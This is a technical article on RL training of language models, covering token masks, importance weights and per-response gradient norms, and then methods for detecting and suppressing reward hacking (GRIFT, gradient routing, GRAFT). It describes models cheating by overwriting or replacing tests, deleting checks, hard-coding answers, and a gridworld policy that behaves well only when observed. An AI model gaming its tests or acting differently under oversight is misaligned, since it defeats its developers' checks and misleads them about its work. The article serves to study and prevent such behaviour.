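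Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's headline gains of 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements, which give large weight to benchmarks with low starting scores. Most of the benefit seems to come from restricting when the PRM is used. In the smaller model, rewarding whole responses with PRM scores on every prompt cut the average to 10.0%, while doing so only on all-failure prompts gave 26.7%. Dr. GRPO, which uses no PRM, reached 26.6%.

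Other methods need no judge. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, train only on the 20% of tokens where the model was most uncertain, measured by the entropy of the next-token distribution, $H_t=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$, where $p_v$ is the probability of vocabulary entry $v$. Among a million tokens from an 8-billion-parameter model, half had an entropy below 0.01 and a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. The high-entropy tokens were often words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning can change direction. The method sets the coefficients of the other 80% to zero but keeps the full token count in the denominator. The setting in TRL is `top_entropy_quantile=0.2`.

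Training with DAPO on only 20% of tokens, instead of all of them, raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 53.7% to 54.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model, from 61.4% to 64.4% for a 14-billion one and from 66.6% to 70.7% for a 32-billion one. Training the 8-billion model on only the other 80% of tokens did far worse than training it on the 20% or on all tokens.

Part of the explanation is that tokens the model predicts confidently contribute little to the gradient. The gradient of $\log\pi_\theta$ with respect to the logits (the model's raw scores for each vocabulary entry) is the chosen token's one-hot vector minus the predicted probabilities. Its length is at most 0.014 if the chosen token had a probability of 0.99, but can be up to 1.41 if the token was unlikely. The mask therefore removes much less than 80% of the gradient. This explains why the mask does little harm,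 but not why it helps the larger models. Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest that it preserves exploration, because the models' overall entropy stayed higher. The 32-billion-parameter model's responses were also 24% longer, which may account for some of its gain.

Wang, Yu and colleagues set the entropy threshold within each batch or microbatch. With small microbatches, whether a token passes the threshold depends on which other responses are on the same GPU.

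GRPO penalizes every step of a wrong answer, even though many wrong answers contain mostly correct steps. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured the effect on individual questions. For each question, they sampled eight responses, took a single GRPO step from the original weights and checked how the log-likelihood of the correct responses had changed. For some questions it fell. Setting all negative advantages to zero produced much larger increases on many questions. However, after full training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this change lowered average accuracy from 41.1% to 39.8%, so the penalties are also useful.

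Their method, NTHR, softens only selected penalties. It gives each token $t$ of a wrong answer the score

$$s_t=\sum_u \alpha_{t,u}\,(h_t\cdot h_u),$$

where $u$ runs over the tokens of the correct responses, $h$ is the model's final hidden state when it predicts a token, and $\alpha_{t,u}$ measures how similar the two tokens' prediction errors are. A high score means that penalizing token $t$ would also make the correct responses less likely. NTHR multiplies the advantage of such tokens by a factor below 1. In one example, the high-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection" in a solution that went wrong only at the end, when it left out one number.

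NTHR raised average accuracy in all five comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. The evidence is weak because each result comes from one greedy answer per question and some of the tests are small. The 2.4-point gain, for a 3-billion-parameter model, comes from five more correct answers on a 40-question test. That model's average on the other four benchmarks fell by 0.1 points.

The next table collects the designs. The gains are not comparable with each other, since the base models, benchmarks and baselines differ.

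| Source of credit | Effect on the coefficients | Extra requirement | Gain in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO's value model | an advantage for each token | a second trained network | no figure here |
| GRPO | the same advantage for the whole response | none | baseline |
| VeriGate | an advantage for each step when all responses fail | a process reward model | 3.0 points (1.5B), 1.6 (7B) |
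| High-entropy tokens | zero for 80% of tokens | each token's entropy | 0.5 points (8B), 3.0 (14B), 4.1 (32B) |
| NTHR | smaller penalties on some tokens in wrong answers | final hidden states | 0.8 to 2.4 points (0.5B to 3B) |

### Weights for sampler-trainer mismatch

The factor $\rho_{i,t}=p/q$ compares the probabilities that two programs running the same weights give a token. Here $q$ now stands for the sampler's probability and $p$ for the trainer's recomputed one. The ratio $r$ measures how far training has moved the policy since the batch was sampled. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, keep $\rho$ and $r$ separate, so that clipping acts only on $r$. If a trainer uses $q$ in place of $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the two ratios combine into one and numerical noise can trigger clipping.

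Multiplying by $\rho$ corrects the gradient on average, but a few tokens can get enormous weights. If the sampler drew a token with probability 0.001 and the trainer gives it probability 0.5, $\rho$ is 500. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found disagreements as extreme as vLLM giving a token a probability of 1 and the trainer giving it 0. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, are especially prone to such disagreements because a tiny numerical difference can send a token to different subnetworks. For one trained model of this kind, Yu and colleagues calculated that exact weights raise the bound on the gradient's error to more than twenty times its value without correction.

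Practical rules therefore limit $\rho$:

| Rule | Weight |
|---|---|
| Truncated importance sampling (TIS) | $\min(\rho,\,C)$ |
| IcePop | $\rho$ inside a fixed range, 0 outside it |
| KPop | 0 if a KL divergence between $p$ and $q$ exceeds a threshold |
| Calibrated importance sampling (CIS) | $\min(\rho,\,1+\lambda(1-p))$ |

Mellum 2 uses an IcePop-type correction. Yao and colleagues introduced TIS, and TRL applies a version of it by default when vLLM does the sampling. TRL's version also has a lower limit, which can raise small ratios. Yu and colleagues found that raising small ratios reduced accuracy on held-out problems, so a positive lower limit needs a reason.

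They designed CIS, where $\lambda$ is a constant threshold, around the fact that the same disagreement has different effects on confident and uncertain tokens. Let $e^{\varepsilon}$ be the trainer's odds for a token, $p/(1-p)$, divided by the sampler's. Then

$$\rho=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}.$$

If the odds differ by a factor of 2, $\rho$ is 1.9 for a token with $p=0.1$ but only 1.01 for one with $p=0.99$. A fixed cap on $\rho$ therefore acts mostly on uncertain tokens, which mattered most in the experiments of Wang, Yu and colleagues. CIS tightens the cap as confidence rises, so that it treats a given disagreement the same way at any confidence level. It had the highest average accuracy of the tested corrections on three mixture-of-experts models. For very confident tokens, though, the margin the cap allows is smaller than the rounding error in the stored log-probabilities. Average accuracy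 was 34.8% with a floor of 0.005 on $1-p$ and 29.0% without it.

Some methods apply the limit to a whole response, using the product of its tokens' ratios, so small errors compound. If every ratio in a 1,000-token response is 1.01, the product is about 21,000.

No weight can help if the sampler reports the wrong $q$. With top-p sampling, the engine discards unlikely tokens and scales up the probabilities of the rest. A token with an original probability of 0.45 might then be selected with probability 0.5. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* treats this as an error separate from numerical noise, and the remedy is to make the sampler report the probabilities it used to draw tokens.

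The effective sample size is useful to log. Swift's *training inference mismatch* defines it as $1/\mathbb{E}[(\rho/\mathbb{E}[\rho])^2]$. It equals 1 when all weights are the same. If 99 tokens have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, it drops to 0.04, and that token dominates the update. The code has to detach the weight whichever weighting rule it uses.

### Gradient that passes through masked tokens

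Setting a token's coefficient to zero removes that token's own term from the sum. It does not stop later tokens from sending gradient through the hidden states at its position. At position $t$ the model reads token $t$, and attention lets every later position use the result. For a linear layer with output $y_t$ at that position, the backpropagated signal is

$$\delta_t=-\sum_{s>t}c_s\,\nabla_{y_t}\log\pi_\theta(o_s\mid q,o_{<s}),$$

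where $c_s$ is the full coefficient of token $s$. The coefficient of token $t$ itself does not appear, because the model predicted that token before reading it. Masking token $t$ therefore leaves $\delta_t$ exactly as it was.

This is usually the desired result for tool output. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) excludes search results from the loss but keeps them in the context, so the model learns to read them without being trained to write them.

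The mistake is to expect the same mask to keep a passage from influencing the weights. Suppose a monitor flags 50 tokens in which a coding model overwrites a failing test, and the developer masks their losses. The tokens that follow, which announce that the test now passes, still have a positive advantage. Their gradient flows back through the flagged positions and strengthens the computation there. Detaching the keys and values, the tensors through which attention reads earlier positions, closes this route:

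```python
# keep is 0 at flagged positions and 1 elsewhere
k = keep * k + (1 - keep) * k.detach()
v = keep * v + (1 - keep) * v.detach()
```

The last flagged position also predicts the next token directly, without attention from a later position, so that token's loss needs a mask too.

Even then, the tokens after the passage train the model to continue from it, and the tokens before it get credit for the reward it earned. To keep the model from learning anything from the cheat, a developer has to mask the whole response.

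### Measuring one response's gradient without storing it

Some interventions require the gradient of each response, for example to cap its size. Storing all these gradients is impractical. One gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model in 32-bit numbers takes 32 gigabytes, so 512 responses would take about 16 terabytes.

The norm alone needs far less memory. For one response, a linear layer's gradient is $G=\sum_t\delta_t x_t^{\top}$. Expanding the squared norm gives

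$$\|G\|^2=\sum_s\sum_t(\delta_s\cdot\delta_t)\,(x_s\cdot x_t).$$

This requires only two tables of dot products, one for the signals and one for the inputs, each with a row and a column for every token. The result is sometimes called a ghost norm because the calculation never builds $G$ in memory.

Take two tokens with $\delta_1=(1,2)$, $x_1=(1,0)$, $\delta_2=(1,0)$ and $x_2=(1,1)$. The full gradient is

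$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\2&0\end{pmatrix},$$

with a squared norm of 9. The tables of dot products are

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying them entry by entry and adding up gives $5+1+1+2=9$.

In PyTorch, a forward hook can save the inputs and a backward hook can supply the signals:

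```python
def squared_norms(delta, x):      # both: responses x tokens x width
    delta, x = delta.float(), x.float()
    d = delta @ delta.transpose(1, 2)
    a = x @ x.transpose(1, 2)
    return (d * a).sum(dim=(1, 2))    # one number per response
```

Adding the results for all linear layers and taking the square root gives each response's gradient norm over those layers. The code assumes one response per row, so if the trainer packs several responses into a row to avoid padding, the tables have to be split at the response boundaries. A matrix used twice in the model, such as an embedding shared between input and output, needs cross terms. The signals also contain the normalization weights, so changing the averaging rule changes the meaning of a threshold on the norm.

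The tables grow with the square of the response length. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, they hold fewer numbers than the gradient only when the response is shorter than about 2,900 tokens. For longer responses, it takes less memory to compute one layer's gradient for one response, record its norm and discard it. This uses 67 megabytes at a time.

Once the gradient norm of each response is known, scaling a response's coefficients can also cap its norm. If a response's gradient has a norm of 50 and the limit is 10, multiplying all the response's coefficients by 0.2 and running the backward pass again gives exactly the capped gradient.

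The same identity gives the dot product of two responses' gradients, with $s$ running over one response and $t$ over the other. If the dot product is negative, a small gradient step on one response alone would increase the other's loss. NTHR's score has this form, restricted to the model's last layer.

### Detecting reward hacking from gradients

A gradient's norm measures its size but not its direction, which may reveal how a response earned its reward. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a method called GRIFT, focusing on cases where plausible-looking written reasoning hides the exploit.

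GRIFT first picks the five layers that change the hidden states most and adds small adapters to them. For each response, it computes the gradient of the ordinary language-modelling loss with respect to the adapters, without using the reward or the advantage. It then compresses this gradient to 1,024 numbers with a fixed random matrix and scales the result to length 1 to get the response's fingerprint. K-means clustering divides the fingerprints into two groups. A strong language model reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group and labels one group as cheating. GRIFT scores every other response by its distances to the two centres.

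The experiments used three tasks. In the mathematics and coding tasks, the prompt leaked a hint, which for mathematics was the correct answer disguised as a problem number. Wang, Pham and colleagues replaced the hint with a wrong one and counted a response as a hack if it succeeded only with the correct hint. The third task used multiple-choice logic questions, which the model could answer by guessing. GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning supported the answer.

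The scores here are F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that were hacks with the share of hacks that were flagged. On the logic task, GRIFT scored around 80%. TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short to see how early the model can answer, scored about 60%, and a language model reading the reasoning scored about 40%. On code, the three methods scored about 80%, 60% and 10%, in the same order. Clustering hidden states instead of gradients did worse at most checkpoints, which suggests that the gradients add information. Restricting the adapters to five layers raised F1 on the logic task by 4 to 10 points and made the method 3.6 times as fast.

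GRIFT had an advantage in this comparison because GPT-5.3 labelled its clusters, whereas a much weaker model, with 32 or 72 billion parameters, read the reasoning. GRIFT also needs a mixture of honest and hacked responses. On the mathematics task, its F1 fell once more than 90% of responses were hacks, because k-means tends to produce groups of similar size.

Wang, Pham and colleagues then used the scores to filter training data. They stopped RL before hacking took over, sampled new responses, kept the correct ones that a detector had not flagged and fine-tuned the model on them. Accuracy without the exploit was as follows:

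| Training | Mathematics | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL continued with the loophole | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Checkpoint before filtering | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuned on random correct responses | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuned after TRACE filtering | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuned after GRIFT filtering | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |
| RL without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% | not applicable |

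GRIFT's lead over TRACE is clearest on code. The lead is about nine questions out of 440 on mathematics and seven out of 230 on logic. In the mathematics and coding tasks, filtering recovered only part of the performance lost to the loophole.

GRIFT could also supply the flags for a gradient mask during RL, but these experiments used it only to select data for supervised fine-tuning. They do not show whether the two clusters would stay separate during GRPO if the flags set the mask at every step and the policy changed in response.

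## Masks that send some gradients to chosen parameters

A parameter mask controls which weights an update reaches, unlike a token mask, which controls how strongly each token affects the update. The simplest parameter masks are fixed and block the same weights for every response. Gradient routing lets the mask depend on the response, so a developer can confine what the model learns from flagged responses to certain weights and later delete them.

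### Fixed masks

Freezing half of a model's layers is a fixed mask, and so is training an adapter on top of frozen weights. A sparse mask is finer because it selects individual entries of each weight matrix. The trainer multiplies the gradient by the mask at every step.

RL seems at first sight to produce such a mask by itself. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared published models before and after training with seven algorithms, including PPO and GRPO. These algorithms left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The changed weights were spread over nearly all matrices in similar proportions. The changes to a typical matrix had almost full rank, so they were not confined to a few directions.

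Mukherjee and colleagues then retrained the starting model on the same data, masking every weight that had not changed in the full run. With PRIME, an RL method that also scores intermediate steps, the masked run reached 72.2% on 500 competition problems, against 69.8% for the full run. The two final models matched on 90.5% of their weights. Finding this kind of mask takes a complete run, so it saves nothing the first time. The mask also transfers only partly to other runs. Two runs of a preference-training method with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance.

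Much of the apparent sparsity comes from rounding. Trainers usually keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights and convert it to bfloat16 (BF16), a less precise 16-bit format, to run the model. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that an update smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size disappears in this conversion, although the master copy still accumulates it. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. At a learning rate of 0.000003, Adam would need roughly 26 steps in the same direction to cross it. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that in the master copy from a GRPO run of a 30-billion-parameter model, only 0.54% of the weights stayed the same after an update.

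Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the comparison of published models using a test scaled to the size of each weight. They found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after RL, and that most of the sparsity vanished when they raised the learning rate. The unchanged weights therefore received gradients. The masked retraining still shows that a model can do without those small changes, but an unchanged BF16 weight does not prove that the weight was irrelevant to RL.

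The choice of weights seems to matter less than one might expect. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) used GRPO to train only a random 1% of the weights. They tested 20 such masks on models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and nearly all matched or beat full training on mathematics and sorting tasks, although any two masks had almost no weights in common. Performance held up with as few as about 0.05% of the weights but fell sharply at 0.01%. Random masks also did better than training only the first or only the last layer. However, the masked runs needed a learning rate at least 100 times higher than full training and collapsed more often. The runs lasted only 100 to 150 steps, so they provide little evidence about long training.

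Zhu and colleagues approximated each pretrained weight matrix with its largest singular components, then built a mask selecting the weights where the approximation had its largest entries. Training only these "principal" weights gave the worst results of any mask they tried, while training small weights outside this set closely followed full training.

None of this gives a developer control over what the model learns. If a model can learn mathematics when almost any 1% of its weights are trained, it can probably learn to cheat the same way. To separate the two, the developer has to use different masks for honest and cheating responses.

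### From a gridworld to pretraining

Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing, which adds new parameters to a model, routes the gradients of selected data to them during training, and then deletes those parameters. Their RL experiment used a policy with 273,000 parameters on a 5-by-5 grid. The policy could walk to a diamond, which the developers wanted, or to a ghost, which they did not. In most episodes, the reward function did not distinguish between the two. The policy received as input whether a square was under oversight, so it could behave well only when observed.

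The network had one expert module for diamonds and one for ghosts, plus a gate that mixed their outputs. When an episode ended on a square under oversight, the trainer updated only the matching expert and trained the gate to select it. On other episodes, it updated the whole network. After training, Cloud and colleagues used the diamond expert alone. With 5% oversight, it performed about as well as the baselines did with six times as much oversight. One baseline penalized reaching ghosts under oversight, and its policy learned to avoid those ghosts and seek out nearby ones that weren't under oversight.

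Routing a few labelled episodes also separated the unlabelled ones, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Routed data creates features in the chosen region that also reduce errors on related unlabelled data, which leaves less error to train the same features in the rest of the network. In a language model, they routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the hidden state, and words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with that dimension too.

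Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to pretraining in *Beyond Data Filtering*, aiming to remove a field of knowledge. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in each layer. Text from the unwanted field updates only this reserved part. For some of the other text, the trainer switches the reserved part off during the forward pass, so the model also learns to work without it.

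In one experiment, developers trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove the Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label, the model retained about as much Spanish after deletion as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. Leakage decreased as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters. In a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method removed biology more thoroughly than filtering out the biology articles did, but it reduced general knowledge by as much as losing about 5% of the training compute would.

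*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended pretraining with routed modules to models of up to 5 billion parameters. Each sensitive field, such as virology or cybersecurity, had its own small module, and deleting a module had nearly the same effect as never training on that field. When half of the data had no labels, the modules isolated the sensitive knowledge better than data filtering did.

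These results made routing look promising for imperfect monitors. But the missing labels in the pretraining experiments were mostly random, while a monitor in RL tends to miss the same kind of cheating every time. In RL the model also generates its own training data, so the data changes as the model learns, unlike in pretraining.

### Detaching an output or detaching weights

Cloud and colleagues masked the outputs of layers, while Shilov and colleagues masked the gradients of the weights themselves. The difference matters most when several trainable modules sit on top of one another. Suppose each layer contains a frozen MLP and two trainable adapters, $g_R$ and $g_F$:

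$$h=x+\operatorname{MLP}(x)+g_R(x)+g_F(x).$$

If $\delta$ is the gradient at $h$ and each $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of one branch with respect to $x$, the layers below receive

$$(I+J_{\text{MLP}}+J_R+J_F)^{\top}\delta .$$

Detaching the output of $g_R$ stops gradients from reaching its weights, but it also removes $J_R$ from this sum. The forward pass still uses $g_R$, so the lower layers receive the gradient of a different function from the one the model computed. Detaching only the weights of $g_R$ keeps $J_R$ in the sum.

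The error can reverse an update. In a simplified example without the frozen MLP, $x=au$ is a single number, where $a$ is a weight in the lower layer's $g_F$. The upper layer computes $h=x-1.5x+0.2x$, where $-1.5x$ comes from $g_R$. The correct derivative of $h$ with respect to $a$ is $-0.3u$. Detaching the output of $g_R$ changes it to $1.2u$, which has the opposite sign and is four times as large in magnitude.

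In PyTorch, `functional_call` runs a module with substitute weights, so one function can detach the weights of a whole adapter:

```python
from torch.func import functional_call

def routed(adapter, x, m):       # m: one factor per response
    fixed = {n: p.detach() for n, p in adapter.named_parameters()}
    return m * adapter(x) + (1 - m) * functional_call(adapter, fixed, (x,))
```

As with the weight mask for a single linear layer, this requires a second evaluation. The factor `m`, which can be 0, 1 or 2, scales only the gradient of the adapter's weights. A test of this code should not use freshly initialized adapters, because many start with their last matrix set to zero. This makes $J_R$ zero too, so both ways of detaching give the same gradients at first and diverge only as training proceeds.

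Masking outputs can also let unwanted data change part of an MLP, because it blocks the gradient to the neurons but not to the matrix that reads from them. In the Wikipedia experiment of Shilov and colleagues, a model trained with output masks finished at about the level that a model trained on filtered data had reached after 20% of its training.

### GRAFT line by line

Ward and colleagues adapted gradient routing to GRPO under the name GRAFT, for gradient routing adapter fine-tuning. They freeze the original model and add two adapters of equal size to every layer. The retain adapter should learn the intended task, and the forget adapter should absorb reward hacking. In simplified form, the algorithm is:

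```
1  for each training step:
2      T = responses to target prompts, both adapters on
3      A = responses to anchor prompts, only the retain adapter on
4      F = responses in T that the monitor flags; U = the rest of T
5      advantage = (reward - mean of unflagged rewards in the group)
                   / (std of all rewards in the group + eps)
6      g_retain = (grad(U) + 0 * grad(F) + grad(A)) / N
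7      g_forget = (grad(U) + 2 * grad(F)) / N
8      update each adapter with its own gradient
9  return the model with only the retain adapter
```

Here `grad` sums the gradients of the responses' losses, and `N` counts the responses in `T` and `A` together.

The model answers the target prompts with both adapters on (line 2), so what the forget adapter has learned affects its responses. This is intentional, because if the model already earns the reward through a cheat that the monitor catches, it gains little by discovering one that the monitor misses.

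Anchor prompts (line 3) train the model in the form the developer will deploy, without the forget adapter. Otherwise, the retain adapter would learn only alongside the forget adapter, and the model might not produce sensible output once the forget adapter is removed. The anchor task should offer no opportunity to cheat, because any cheating it rewarded would be trained directly into the deployed weights.

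The monitor's flags (line 4) affect the baseline (line 5) but not the target rewards. Suppose a group contains an honest success with reward 1, an honest failure with reward 0 and two flagged cheats with reward 1 each. The ordinary mean is 0.75, so the honest responses would have advantages of +0.25 and −0.75 before division by the standard deviation. The retain adapter learns only from these two, so its average advantage would be negative and training would push it away from its own responses. Ward and colleagues found that such a negative average made the deployed model unstable. Averaging only the unflagged rewards gives a baseline of 0.5, so the honest responses get advantages of +0.5 and −0.5, and each cheat gets +0.5.

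With this change, the trainer subtracts the same number from every reward in the group, so a flagged cheat and an unflagged one with equal rewards still have equal advantages. The change therefore does not bring back the problem with reward penalties. If the monitor flags the whole group, the trainer uses the ordinary mean as the baseline. If only one response is unflagged, its advantage is zero whatever its reward.

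The masks themselves are in lines 6 and 7:

| Response | Adapters used to sample it | Factor for the retain adapter | Factor for the forget adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, not flagged | both | 1 | 1 |
| Target, flagged | both | 0 | 2 |
| Anchor | retain only | 1 | none |

The factor of 2 keeps the total reinforcement about the same for flagged and unflagged responses, because an unflagged response changes two adapters of equal size and a flagged response changes only one of them. Without the doubling, training would reinforce flagged cheats about half as strongly as unflagged ones, and the monitor would act as a weak reward penalty. If the adapters differed in size, 2 would be the wrong factor.

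A modified Adam then takes the step without cancelling these factors (line 8). At the end, the developer deletes the forget adapter (line 9).

Unflagged responses update both adapters because the monitor misses some cheats. If they updated only the retain adapter, every missed cheat would train only the weights that the developer keeps. But updating both adapters puts some of the intended skill in the forget adapter, and that skill is lost when the developer removes that adapter.

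### Why MLP adapters worked better than LoRA

The usual adapter for language models is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. Ward and colleagues tried LoRA and found that it separated the behaviours less well than small MLPs placed beside the original one. Each of their adapters computes

$$g(x)=W_{\text{down}}\big(\operatorname{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big),$$

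where SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function. $W_{\text{down}}$ starts at zero, so the adapters have no effect until training changes them.

Their explanation concerns the unflagged responses. Two LoRA adapters on the same matrix $W$ produce $W+\Delta_1+\Delta_2$. If each $\Delta$ could be any matrix, the loss would depend only on their sum, and therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_1}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_2}$$

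for every unflagged response. The two adapters would learn the same thing from all of this data, including any cheats that the monitor missed. Real LoRA adapters have low rank, which weakens the effect without necessarily removing it. Two MLP adapters have separate hidden neurons with their own nonlinearities, so the same response can change them in different ways. This account is plausible, but Ward and colleagues argue it from the limiting case and did not test it directly.

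LoRA can work when the adapters do not share data. Roland and colleagues trained one LoRA adapter for each field on top of a model that had seen only filtered text, and removing the adapters worked about as well as removing routed modules. However, unlike the MLP modules, the LoRA adapters interfered with each other when several were active at once.

### Software

Ward and colleagues built GRAFT on a modified version of TRL's GRPO trainer and have published the code. They ported some optimizations from verl, including packed forward passes. They also wrote their own connection to vLLM, partly to run their MLP adapters. The sampler has to produce target responses with both adapters and anchor responses with one, which an ordinary single-model setup does not provide.

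A simple implementation runs separate forward and backward passes for flagged, unflagged and anchor responses. For their smallest model, Ward and colleagues wrote a custom kernel that handles these cases in parallel. Switching both adapters off recovers the reference policy, so the KL penalty doesn't require a second copy of the model.

Deployment is easier because an MLP with two more MLPs beside it is equivalent to one wider MLP. For a retain adapter with output scale $s$, the merged matrices are

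$$W'_{\text{gate}}=\begin{pmatrix}W_{\text{gate}}\\ W^{R}_{\text{gate}}\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'_{\text{up}}=\begin{pmatrix}W_{\text{up}}\\ W^{R}_{\text{up}}\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'_{\text{down}}=\begin{pmatrix}W_{\text{down}} & sW^{R}_{\text{down}}\end{pmatrix}.$$

For a 32-billion-parameter model, Ward and colleagues merged both adapters, which added 128 neurons per layer, and set the forget adapter's part of $W'_{\text{down}}$ to zero. The result is a standard Qwen3 checkpoint that vLLM can load without special code. Leaving out the forget neurons, as in the formula, gives the same outputs and keeps their remaining weights out of the released file. Someone could still train the behaviour back into either version. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, 350 steps of fine-tuning on a mixture that was half biology restored the deleted knowledge to the level of an ordinary model.

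### An arithmetic task with an 8-billion-parameter model

The main RL experiment used Qwen3-8B in the coding environment Countdown-Code. The model receives a few integers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each integer once and equals the target. It returns one file with its solution and another with the test. The environment gives full reward if that solution passes that test, so the model can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the check that each number appears once, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor caught every replaced test but none of the other cheats.

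Before RL, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples so that it would more reliably discover how to cheat. It then cheated in 4.7% of responses. GRAFT's anchor prompts came from LeetCode, a collection of programming problems. The runs lasted 200 steps, with eight seeds for GRAFT and three for each alternative.

| Method | Responses that cheat |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7% |
| Ordinary GRPO | more than half |
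| Reward penalty | about 26%, by deleting the check |
| Two adapters without routing, one removed | about 22% |
| GRAFT before removal | up to 38%, by replacing the test |
| GRAFT after removal | 1.6% |

Routing clearly reduced cheating, since training the same two adapters without routing and then removing one left a high rate of cheating. Under GRAFT, the kinds of cheating that the monitor could not detect never rose above their starting rates.

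Ward and colleagues measured honest skill on a version of the task without the two files, where cheating is impossible. In this clean environment, GRAFT raised the solve rate by about 16 percentage points over the starting model, matching the best alternatives. A separate comparison in the same paper reports "task performance" rising from 60.2% to 79.2%, a gain of 19 points, but does not define that measure, so the 16-point figure is safer to quote.

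Two alternatives also deliberately make the model cheat during training. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction or permission to cheat, then drops it after training. Preventative steering adds a vector associated with cheating to the model's hidden states, then removes it after training. Both reduced cheating without eliminating it and scored lower on the honest task. But when only half of the prompts allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT on both measures, and it needs no adapters. Ordinary GRPO collapsed in two of three seeds, but its learning rate was three times GRAFT's, so the collapses do not show that GRAFT makes training more stable.

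The forget adapter's cheating sometimes carried over to new tasks. On LeetCode problems with visible tests, the model with both adapters cheated in 39.6% of responses, mostly by hard-coding the expected answers, which was not possible in the training task. The starting model cheated in 11.5% of responses and the deployed model in 9.9%. In four of five other prompt formats, the cheating did not carry over, and removing the adapter lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points.

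### Six toy tasks with a 135-million-parameter model

Ward and colleagues could vary the conditions with SmolLM2-135M. The banana question comes from one of six toy tasks; others ask the model to add numbers, sort a list or repeat a phrase. Cheating earned no reward on half of the prompts in each task. Every step used 512 target responses and 128 anchor responses, and each result is an average over three seeds.

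Reward penalties again suppressed only the cheats that the monitor could detect, as did discarding flagged responses. GRAFT's deployed model cheated least in every task and still improved on the starting model, although penalties often gave higher scores on the intended task. GRAFT still led to less cheating than penalties when the monitor caught only 50%, 25% or 10% of the cheats it was supposed to detect.

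GRAFT's deployed model also had some penalty training, which complicates the comparison. The anchor prompts came from the same tasks, with a penalty on flagged responses, because the small model learned little from unrelated anchor tasks. A further test used anchor prompts on which cheating was impossible. GRAFT still removed all cheating, even with 16 target responses for each anchor response, but the anchors alone could account for much of the improvement on the intended task.

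### Agentic coding with a 32-billion-parameter model

The largest experiment used supervised fine-tuning instead of RL. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recordings of stronger models solving programming tasks in a terminal. Half of the recordings contained cheating, and the researchers labelled a random 20% of those and routed them to the forget adapter. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks, once with an instruction to cheat in the prompt and once without.

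With that prompt, the GRAFT model cheated in none of 99 cases, which is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The untrained model and a model trained only on honest recordings both cheated on about 30% of tasks, and the two adapters without routing cheated on about 80%. GRAFT solved as many tasks honestly as the model trained on honest recordings. Each method was trained with only one seed. Ward and colleagues also point out that ignoring an explicit instruction is not always desirable.

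Without the prompt, the methods differed little. Most cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks, and the two adapters without routing solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did. The experiment supports the claim that routing can separate behaviours in a large model, but it cannot show how a large model would respond to routing in RL, where the model's own cheating changes its training data.

### Where GRAFT failed

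GRAFT does not change the reward, so it cannot help when cheating replaces the intended behaviour. In the sorting task, copying the list in its original order earned an easy reward on some prompts, and an explicit format instruction marked the prompts where copying earned nothing. When Ward and colleagues replaced this instruction with a subtler cue, the model copied the list on every prompt. Training then had no sorted lists to reinforce, so the retain adapter did not learn to sort. A reward penalty did slightly better because it made sorting worthwhile on more prompts.

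A different failure appeared in the addition task, where the model cheated by adding intensifiers to its answer. The original monitor caught answers with "indeed" and missed those with only "actually", "exactly" or "quite". When Ward and colleagues swapped the two sets, the GRAFT model cheated about 60% of the time. The same swap did little harm in two other tasks, where the monitor still caught a substantial share of the cheating.

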